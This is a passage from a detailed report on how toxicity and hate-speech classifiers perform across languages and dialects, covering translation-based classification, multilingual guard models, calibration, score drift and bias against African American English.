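| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Bell and colleagues compared translating text before classifying it with classifying it directly in its original language. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where they could compare the two, when the direct classifiers were trained on data from a different source than the test data. It did better in 12 of 16 when both methods used the same classifier. When the direct classifiers were trained on data from the same source as the test data, translation did better in only three of seven languages: Amharic, German and Turkish.

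Four of translation's 13 wins mean little because its AUCs in those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) were only 0.44 to 0.49, so harmless texts scored higher than toxic ones more often than not. Hindi and Hebrew also had AUCs below 0.5 with both methods. If the classifiers had been guessing, some combinations would have landed above 0.5, so reversed labels or some other systematic fault seems more likely. The five Indian languages all come from the same dataset. Without these six languages, translation won in nine of ten, so the main finding still holds, though mostly for languages with plenty of text online.

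The method of comparison also favoured translation, because Bell and colleagues took the best result for each language and translation offered more combinations to choose from. In Thai, for example, they could pair any of five translators with several English classifiers, but few classifiers accepted Thai directly.

Bell and colleagues found that translation helped more in languages with more web text and in languages with better translations into English. The link with web text is uncertain, because half of the 12 languages it is based on had AUCs below 0.5 and relatively little web text. Amharic is also an exception to it, with the least web text of all 17 languages but the highest score after translation. The link with translation quality is based on just seven languages, but only one of them had an AUC below 0.5.

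Language models sometimes refuse to translate abuse, so the classifier scores the refusal instead of the comment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused most often in Thai. Bell and colleagues reduced refusals in every language by fine-tuning the model on ordinary translation examples. Fine-tuning also raised the classifier's AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with more web text.

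### Collecting labels in the new language

The most direct way to teach a classifier local insults is to collect comments in the language and have its speakers label them. In Russian, a classifier trained this way reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for translation and 0.81 for the best classifier trained on other data. But the test comments came from the same source as the training comments, so the classifier may do worse on another website, where people discuss different topics and use different slang.

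Collecting enough toxic examples is expensive. If 1% of comments are toxic, annotators have to read 10,000 randomly chosen comments to find about 100 toxic ones. Developers often save time by searching for comments that contain words from a list, but the training data then includes too little abuse without those words. The classifier's scores also reflect the annotators' judgements, including their views of dialects.

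### Large language models as judges

An operator can prompt a large language model to label a text as toxic or not, and sometimes to give a reason. This requires no labelled examples, but the model may work poorly in some languages, and running a large model on every message is expensive.

Bell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, both on the original texts and on English translations. Across all languages, translation followed by a traditional classifier was slightly more accurate than either. The advantage was largest in the seven low-resource languages, those with the least web text, where this combination was the most accurate in six. But these seven are Amharic and the six languages with AUCs below 0.5, so this result is weak evidence against language-model judges. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and much stronger models are now available.

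Developers can make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on labelled prompts and replies. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, lists eight languages for Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023. Later guards cover more languages, mostly with the help of machine translation.

### How PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were built

PolyGuard covers 17 languages and was trained on 1.91 million examples (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*). About 1.47 million are machine translations from WildGuardMix, an English collection of chatbot prompts and replies. The other 0.43 million are real conversations between users and chatbots in various languages.

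Language models also assigned the safety categories. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o categorised the English examples, and a larger Llama model chose the category when the two differed. Kumar and colleagues then copied the English labels to the translations. They used GPT-4o alone for the real conversations because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly outside English.

To check the translations, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 examples per language. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100. The raters often disagreed about what was harmful, with an agreement of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the majority's verdict on a translation nearly always matched its verdict on the English original, with an agreement of 0.94. This supports copying the labels, although raters who see both versions together may tend to label them alike. The data also lacks abuse that nobody would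 write in English, and this check cannot detect that gap.

Kumar and colleagues also trained separate versions of PolyGuard on each kind of data. The table shows F1 scores for the version based on the language model Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training data | PolyGuard's own test | Other multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Real conversations only | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.75 |

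The translations improved the score on PolyGuard's own test, which also consists of translations from WildGuardMix. On the other tests, the real conversations worked just as well, even though there were fewer than a third as many. A much smaller version of PolyGuard did better with the translations, scoring 0.70 on the other tests with translations alone and 0.65 without them.

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supports 119 languages and dialects, but its safety training covered far fewer. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 1.19 million training examples were 27% Chinese and 22% English. The developers used Alibaba's own translation model to translate their original examples into 15 more languages, then checked the translations automatically and reviewed a sample by hand. Other Qwen models did most of the labelling by majority vote.

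If the originals were all in Chinese and English, about 100 of the 119 languages had no safety examples. In these languages, the guard depends on what Qwen3, the language model it is built on, learned in pretraining. A larger base model seems to help. On a set of toxic prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.90 in English and an average of 0.72 in 30 languages other than the ten the developers reported separately. The largest scored 0.92 and 0.84. These figures count borderline texts as unsafe.

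The amount of translated English is harder to determine in Qwen3Guard than in PolyGuard, because Qwen3Guard's developers do not distinguish between examples translated from English and those translated from Chinese. Like translation from English, translation from Chinese does not supply insults that only Thai or Arabic speakers use.

### When a script becomes a warning sign

Unbalanced translation of training data can teach a guard to treat a script as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this happening at the US company Astroware AI. An early version of the guard's training data included harmless prompts in English, but the developers translated only harmful ones into other languages, so every prompt in Chinese characters was labelled "unsafe". The model could get all the Chinese examples right by recognising the script and ignoring the meaning. As a result, it was almost certain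 that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe.

To fix this, the developers translated both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages, so that neither the script nor the topic would indicate the label. For each kind of harmful request, they had generated a harmless one with similar vocabulary. For example, a request for arson techniques might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise arson.

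Keeping harmful and harmless prompts balanced was difficult because the translation models refused to translate some harmful prompts, typically between 5% and 20% per language. At least one refusal in Swahili was mistakenly kept and labeled harmless. A second model checked whether translations preserved the harmful intent, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

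They describe the remedy as partial. The table shows the error rates of the smaller of the two HaloGuard models and the share of training examples that were harmful.

| Language group | Harmful share of training examples | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
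| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The last two rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai, which are the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in PolyGuard's test. The published average false-positive rate, 23.9%, matches the table's figures if each group has as many languages as it does in that test.

The guard flagged harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts about as often as English ones, but it flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. The larger model did only slightly better, flagging 60.7% of the Hindi prompts and 52.6% of the Thai ones. A non-Latin script alone therefore no longer seems to raise the score much, and something else must explain the Hindi and Thai results.

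*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the high error rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to thin training coverage, partly because harmful examples were scarce. But harmful examples were even scarcer in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which had much lower error rates. Better explanations may be that the developers held back more Indic and Southeast Asian examples from training and lost more to refusals. Tokenisation may also contribute, since tokenisers tend to split Devanagari and Thai text into many pieces.

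*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, November 2026) reports another shortcut, in a classifier that screens chatbot replies. The first version mostly judged the user's prompt and ignored the reply. Given pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 training replies designed to correct this, and averaged the retrained model with the original. The average F1 score on six English tests rose from 0.73 to 0.84.

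Lenin and colleagues also trained a multilingual version on about 1.06 million conversations from PolyGuard's training data. It scored 0.83 on PolyGuard's test, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier guard. Both the training data and the test are largely translations from WildGuardMix, so the improvement may not carry over to what people write in their own languages.

Many guards are also unsuitable for moderating posts, however many languages they cover. HaloGuard 1.0 detects harmful requests to a chatbot, so it gives a score near zero to a plain insult, even one in English such as "fuck you, you piece of garbage".

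## Why one threshold gives different errors in different languages

A service that flags every comment scoring above 0.7 can expect the same error rates in every language only if a score of 0.7 means the same thing in each. Even then, the share of flags that are correct will vary if abuse is more common in some languages than in others. Researchers who checked large samples of tweets found that the meaning of a score and the frequency of abuse both differed between languages.

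### What calibration involves

To check a classifier's calibration, testers group a sample of texts by score, have people label them, and compare each group's scores with the share of its texts labeled toxic. They have to do this separately for each language.

Suppose a classifier ranks comments equally well in two languages but adds 0.2 to every score in the second. A threshold of 0.7 then catches comments in the second language that would have scored just over 0.5 in the first. The service blocks more harmless comments there and misses less abuse. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC is the same in both languages, and a table of AUCs by language won't show the fault. Once someone notices the problem, the service can fix it by raising the threshold to 0.9 in the second language.

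The meaning of a score also depends on how common abuse was in the texts the developers used for calibration. According to Hartmann and colleagues, half of those texts were toxic in Perspective's case. In such a collection, a comment that scores 0.8 has an 80% probability of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score are 19 times lower, which makes the probability about 17%. Where 0.7% are toxic, it is less than 3%. These figures assume that the toxic and harmless comments on the forum otherwise resemble those in the collection. Scores can therefore be well calibrated for one forum and badly calibrated for another in the same language.

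### Perspective's German scores

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. The study's first sample was 2.7 million random tweets posted from 11 European countries between 2018 and 2021. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries.

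To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the team scored tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.026 for the Italian ones. When the team machine-translated the German tweets into English and scored them again, the median was 0.012.

The distribution of German scores also had sharp spikes, whereas in other languages the number of tweets fell smoothly as the score rose. The ten most common German scores, measured to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all German tweets in the random sample. A working model should almost never give two different tweets exactly the same score.

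Nogara and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Umlauts.** German tweets without any special characters had the same spikes, with a median of 0.07 against 0.08 for the rest. Swedish also uses ä and ö, but tweets from Sweden had no spikes.
- **Particular words.** Two simple classifiers could not tell from the words which tweets had the suspicious scores. The words most typical of those tweets were very common ones, such as "nicht" ("not"), and tweets without them had spikes too.
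- **Softening in translation.** A translation program might leave out swear words, which would lower the English scores. But Italian tweets scored almost the same after translation into English. When the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher.
- **Topic or website.** Summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, and the German scores again had spikes. Summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had none.

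The cause is unknown because outsiders can't inspect the model. It was not a brief malfunction, since the team scored the random tweets in September 2022 and the other texts at least a year later.

Nogara and colleagues estimated the effect on moderation by counting how many of 10,000 German vaccine tweets would exceed various thresholds in German and in English translation. At a threshold of 0.7, a service would remove ten times more tweets in German. Across all thresholds, the median increase was 430% for tweets and 410% for users. They summarise this as more than four times as many removals, but a 430% increase means 5.3 times as many.

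Nobody labelled these tweets by hand, so the ratio is not a false-positive rate. The tenfold figure probably also depends on a small number of English tweets, because few will score above 0.7 when the median score is 0.012. But the comparison uses the same messages in both languages, so differences in what people wrote are unlikely to explain the gap.

A higher threshold for German would remove much of the excess, but it would not fix the spikes. A threshold can't separate tweets with identical scores, even if only some of them are abusive.

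### A Hindi insult that scored 0.10

Perspective also underrated abuse in some languages. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) tested it on pairs of short sentences that differed in only a word or phrase.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Madarchod, let it go!" | 0.10 |
| "Motherfucker, let it go!" | 0.97 |
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
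| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |

The first two sentences contain the same insult, in Hindi and in English. No threshold classifies all four sentences correctly. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi insult would also flag the remark about Californians, and the remark about Tamilians, people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, scores far higher than the Hindi insult. Unlike in German, the scores here are in the wrong order, so a separate threshold for India would not help.

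Ghosh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but they also developed a systematic way to find such words. They searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. The Indian list had 666 words. They then replaced "person" with each listed noun or name in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and measured how much the score changed.

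The words fell into four groups. Well-known English insults raised every sentence's score to a high level. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" mainly raised the scores of sentences in the middle of the range. Local slurs such as "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists, had a weaker effect than the English insults, and the remaining words had hardly any effect.

The team asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group with "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than the words that barely affected the score. They considered the group with "presstitute" more offensive than either. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Nigerian raters judged the Nigerian group that included "feminist" slightly more offensive than the group meant to contain local slurs. Outsiders who correct a classifier for another country can therefore introduce new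 errors.

These scores date from before December 2021, when Jigsaw launched its byte-based model, so Perspective may now rate the Hindi insult differently.

### Scores that change after retraining

Developers retrain classifiers to correct faults and keep up with new slang, but retraining can also change which texts a given threshold flags. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers use the first half of each sentence as a prompt to test whether a language model will continue it abusively.

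The collection contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale, based on scores obtained by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences in February 2023, only 5,228 were in the top quarter and 48,600 were in the bottom one. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. A service that kept its threshold at 0.5 would therefore have flagged about half as many of these prompts in 2023 as in 2020.

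Much smaller changes can affect comparisons between systems. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used Perspective to score text from 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

They found no announcement that would explain such large shifts, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, users could not stay with an earlier version. The test doesn't show which scores were more accurate, and the lower ones may well have been an improvement. It also doesn't cover other languages, but retraining may shift scores by different amounts in different languages, so a service with a separate threshold for German would have to recheck it after each update. For benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly scoring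 a fixed set of texts, which would reveal a change even if the provider didn't announce it. A moderation team could do the same with a set in each language.

### How prevalence changes precision

Even if a service corrected all these faults, its flags could still be less reliable in some languages. Prevalence, the false-positive rate and the detection rate (the share of harmful posts that the filter flags) together determine precision.

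precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The top of the fraction is the share of all posts that are harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and flagged, to give the share of all posts that are flagged. The table applies the formula to a filter that flags 80% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones, for 100,000 posts at each prevalence.

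| Prevalence | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |
| 1.7% | 1,360 | 4,915 | 22% |

The filter has the same error rates in all three rows, but more than one flag in five is right at the highest prevalence and only one in 32 at the lowest. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because nearly all posts are harmless in every row.

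To reach a precision of 50% with the same detection rate, the filter would need a false-positive rate of 1.4% at the highest prevalence but 0.16% at the lowest. In practice, a service would have to raise its threshold much further where abuse is rare, and would then miss more of it. When prevalence differs, an imperfect filter can't have the same miss rate, false-positive rate and precision in every language, so the service has to choose which to equalise. Equal false-positive rates give people who write harmless posts the same chance of being flagged, whichever language they use. If the service deletes flagged posts without review, equal precision matters too, because it makes a flag equally likely to be correct in every language.

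### HateDay

The three prevalences in the table are real figures from HateDay, a collection of tweets that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built to find out how well classifiers work on ordinary social media traffic. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The team started with nearly all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million, and excluded retweets. They then drew 240,000 tweets at random, with 20,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

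Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. Tweets counted as hateful if they attacked or threatened people for a characteristic such as religion, gender or political allegiance, and as offensive if they contained insults or swearing without such a target. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets were obviously neutral, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they agreed on hate.

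The team tested Perspective's identity-attack score, the most popular open classifiers for each language, and two small language models. They measured average precision. To calculate it, testers go down the tweets from the highest score, note the precision at each hateful one, and average the results. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the percentage of tweets that are hateful.

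Across all models, average precision was 87.2% on functional tests, 40% on datasets from earlier academic research and 9.4% on the random tweets. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real performance.

Part of this gap arises because researchers look for hateful posts when they build datasets, and the higher prevalence raises precision even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. The 9.4% is still well above the roughly 0.7% that a random ranking would get. The classifiers did find hateful tweets, but not nearly accurately enough for a service to delete everything they flagged.

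### Differences between the languages

Two years later, several members of the team published a larger test on tweets from the same day, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Annotators labeled 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups. Of the 240,000 sampled at random across the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful. The change of definition mattered most in German, where two-thirds of the hate in HateDay was political. The share of hateful German tweets fell from 1.0% to 0.25%.

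The table gives the average precision of the best classifier for each language in both tests. The HateDay figures include the margins of error.

| Language | Average precision, HateDay | Hateful tweets, 2026 test | Average precision, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% ± 6.0 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Spanish | 34.1% ± 6.2 | 0.32% | 28% |
| German | 19.3% ± 5.0 | 0.25% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% ± 6.9 | 0.11% | 21% |
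| Indonesian | 11.1% ± 5.9 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Arabic | 10.2% ± 5.6 | 0.25% | 8% |
| English | 10.1% ± 3.5 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Turkish | 6.5% ± 3.8 | 0.50% | 2% |

In HateDay, the five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three averaged 9.3%. The European lead comes mainly from French and Spanish, but English did no better than Arabic despite having the most labelled data of any language.

The prevalence of hateful tweets explains some of the differences but not all. Turkish had the second-highest share in the 2026 test, which should have made high precision easier, but it came last. Portuguese had the lowest share and came third. Perspective doesn't support Turkish, yet it did better on Turkish tweets than the open Turkish classifier.

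The margins of error are wide because the samples contain so few hateful tweets. HateDay has 31 from Kenya, and the 2026 test has 32 in Portuguese and 58 in English. A few tweets could change the order of the languages in the lower half of the table. The figures also slightly overstate performance, because both teams picked the best classifier for each language using the same tweets on which they report its results.

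### What the classifiers got wrong

Most of the wrong flags in HateDay were offensive tweets mistaken for hateful ones. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, so a classifier that mistakes even a small share of them for hate produces many wrong flags. Other wrongly flagged tweets quoted hate speech, were replies that couldn't be judged without the conversation, or were harmless sentences only a few letters different from hateful ones.

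Among the hateful tweets that the classifiers missed, attacks on political groups were over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples and attacks based on gender in seven. Political hate was among the most common kinds in the English tweets, but academic datasets contain little of it. In the Indian tweets, 41% of the hate was religious, mostly against Muslims, and Indian datasets cover religion well. Perspective reached an average precision of 42.9% on the Indian tweets and 12.3% on the American ones.

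Tonneau, Liu and colleagues compared the targets of hate in each sample with the targets that earlier datasets covered. The best classifier did better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. If this is right, a thousand more labelled examples will help little unless they cover the groups that people in that country attack. But the correlation comes from only 12 samples, and India's high prevalence of hate would have raised its average precision however well the targets matched.

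The Nigerian results show how much these scores depend on the definition of hate. In HateDay, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% for Nigeria, while Perspective scored 8.6%. HateDay's annotation rules drew partly on those used to label the classifier's training data. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues tested the same classifier using Twitter's policy to define hate, it scored lower than Perspective, which reached only 5%.

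The open classifiers in HateDay were the most popular ones in August 2024. The two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, usually did worse, but they were small, and the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. HateDay asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This method allows only four different scores, so it ranks tweets very coarsely.

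The 2026 test added GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, which detected most of the hate but with very low precision. Some of its apparent errors may come from its instructions, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, but even a small false-positive rate will still produce many false flags when hateful tweets are so rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a model that caught every hateful tweet would need a false-positive rate below 0.3% for half its flags to be right.

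### How much people would have to read

Because automatic deletion would remove so many harmless tweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues also considered having moderators check the tweets a classifier flags. The same quantities as before determine the share of all tweets that moderators would have to read.

share to review = (detection rate × prevalence) / precision

Moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hate. In English, 10% came to 5.1 million tweets a day. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read 10% of tweets, they would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. If they read 1%, they would find 20% to 40% in most samples.

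This is still far better than reading tweets at random, where finding 80% of the hate means reading 80% of the tweets. In the 2026 test, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Large platforms may need less review than these figures suggest, because they can also use private models, user reports and account history. They publish too little about their error rates for outsiders to check this.

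Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimated that, at 100 tweets an hour, it would take about 8,900 full-time moderators to see 80% of the hateful tweets in all eight languages if one person checked each tweet, and 26,700 if three did. Their wages would equal 5.5% of Twitter's 2021 revenue with one person per tweet and 16.6% with three. Moderators could avoid some of this work by starting with tweets that many people had already liked, shared or answered, since two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes.

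With the staff the company reported in 2023, moderators would have seen about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish, even though the classifier was better at ranking Spanish tweets. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in people's exposure to hate. Much of that difference is due to volume, as Arabic had more than nine times as many tweets as German that day.

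## Why dialects are scored as more toxic

Classifiers can also score varieties of a single language differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers don't hear the second sentence as an insult. On a news site with Coral's default threshold of 0.8, the software would have asked the writer to revise that sentence.

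African American English (AAE) has more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Sabadin and colleagues call it the best-documented case of a dialect penalty. The main studies, from 2019 to 2022, tested classifiers that are now old, but they show how the penalty arises.

Most of them identify AAE with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues released in 2016. Blodgett's team matched the locations of tweets with census data to find words typical of areas with many Black residents. The model uses these words to estimate how likely a tweet is to be AAE. This estimate is only a rough guide to the writer's race, because many African Americans don't write AAE and some other people do.

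### How training data linked AAE with abuse

Abuse is rare, so researchers who build training data usually search for it. To build a dataset of 24,783 tweets, published in 2017, Thomas Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber later acknowledged in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that the search brought in too many tweets in African American English (AAE), because some terms common in AAE were also more frequent on Twitter than the rest of the list. Annotators labeled only 17% of the tweets in the dataset as harmless.

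A 2018 dataset of about 100,000 tweets combines a random sample with negative tweets that contain Hatebase terms. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that some topics in the dataset were disproportionately associated with African American English (AAE) and disproportionately labelled abusive.

Crowdworkers labelled both datasets from the text alone, without knowing who was writing to whom. Nearly half of the workers for the 2018 dataset were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all knew enough English for the task. Sap and colleagues found that the more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the 2017 dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the 2018 one (0.35). These correlations barely changed when the team left out all the tweets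 containing any given word, so no single word explained them.

The correlations don't show whether the workers misjudged the dialect or the keyword searches had picked out unusually rude AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore had new workers label 1,351 of the tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some saw the text and the tweet's likely dialect, and some saw the text and the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

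| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. They suggest that missing context accounts for part of the problem. But the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example. Some workers may just have been following the instructions or trying to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no independent standard for which labels were right.

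### What the classifiers learned

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from training. They compared AAE tweets with white-aligned tweets, whose wording Blodgett's model associates with white Americans.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
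| 2018 dataset | Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers made these errors even when judged against the workers' own labels, so they had exaggerated the link between dialect and abuse. They also missed more abuse in white-aligned tweets. The error rates also count hateful tweets that the classifiers called offensive and spam that they called harmless, so they don't measure only over-blocking and missed harm.

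The penalty doesn't depend entirely on Blodgett's model. Sap and colleagues also used tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people.

Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including these two. They then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table gives the rate at which each classifier applied a label to AAE tweets, divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets. The last two columns cover only tweets that contain the n-word (spelled with a final -a) or the word "bitch".

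| Training data | Label | All tweets | With the n-word | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, labelled by researchers | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2016, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2017, harassment | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
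| 2018 dataset | Hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

With the 2017 dataset, the classifier labeled 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. If a platform used it, AAE speakers would receive far more warnings and lose far more posts. Nobody outside the platforms can count how often this happens in practice. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* that Twitter and other platforms don't disclose exactly how they identify hate speech.

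### Whether AAE speakers swear more

Unequal flag rates alone do not prove that a classifier is wrong. If people who write AAE swear more often, even a perfect profanity filter will flag a larger share of their posts. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson and colleagues concede that they can't rule out real differences in how often the two groups post abuse.

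The last two columns of the table partly support this objection, because most of the ratios are much closer to 1 when both groups' tweets contain the same word. But some of these ratios could hardly be far from 1. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset, for example, called 99% of tweets with "bitch" offensive, whichever group wrote them.

The two words are also too rare to explain most of the difference. That classifier gave one of its negative labels to 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of almost 14 percentage points. At most 4% of the AAE tweets contained either word, so the two words can account for no more than 4 of those points. Other swear words may account for more. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on four collections of writing and speech. Even with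 controls for grammar, word categories and meaning, most of the tools were biased against AAE expressions.

Flagging a post for swearing is an error only if the service allows swearing. To separate errors from real differences in how often posts break the service's rule, testers therefore need posts in African American English (AAE) that people who know the dialect have labelled under that rule.

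### Swear words and grammar

Harris and colleagues tested which features of AAE led to flags. They trained newer classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

After these tweets were reworded to remove swear words, the share that the 2017 classifier called offensive or hateful fell from 99% to 66%, and the share that the 2018 classifier called abusive or hateful fell from 96% to 57%. Swear words therefore have a large effect on the classifications, but the reworded tweets were still flagged about twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Some of the remaining flags come from faulty rewording. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% were free of swear words and had kept their meaning.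 People may also swear more in tweets that are hostile for other reasons.

Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed that removing swear words reduces flags, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement words they chose.

Grammar seemed to matter little when Harris and colleagues looked separately at tweets with four kinds of AAE grammar, including double negatives and "be" for habitual actions. The 2017 classifier labelled 25% to 29% of each kind offensive, compared with 28% of all the AAE tweets. However, they compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, which probably had dialect features of their own, so the result can't show whether the same sentence would score lower in standard English grammar. Harris and colleagues recommend that comparison for future work.

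### Annotators' beliefs

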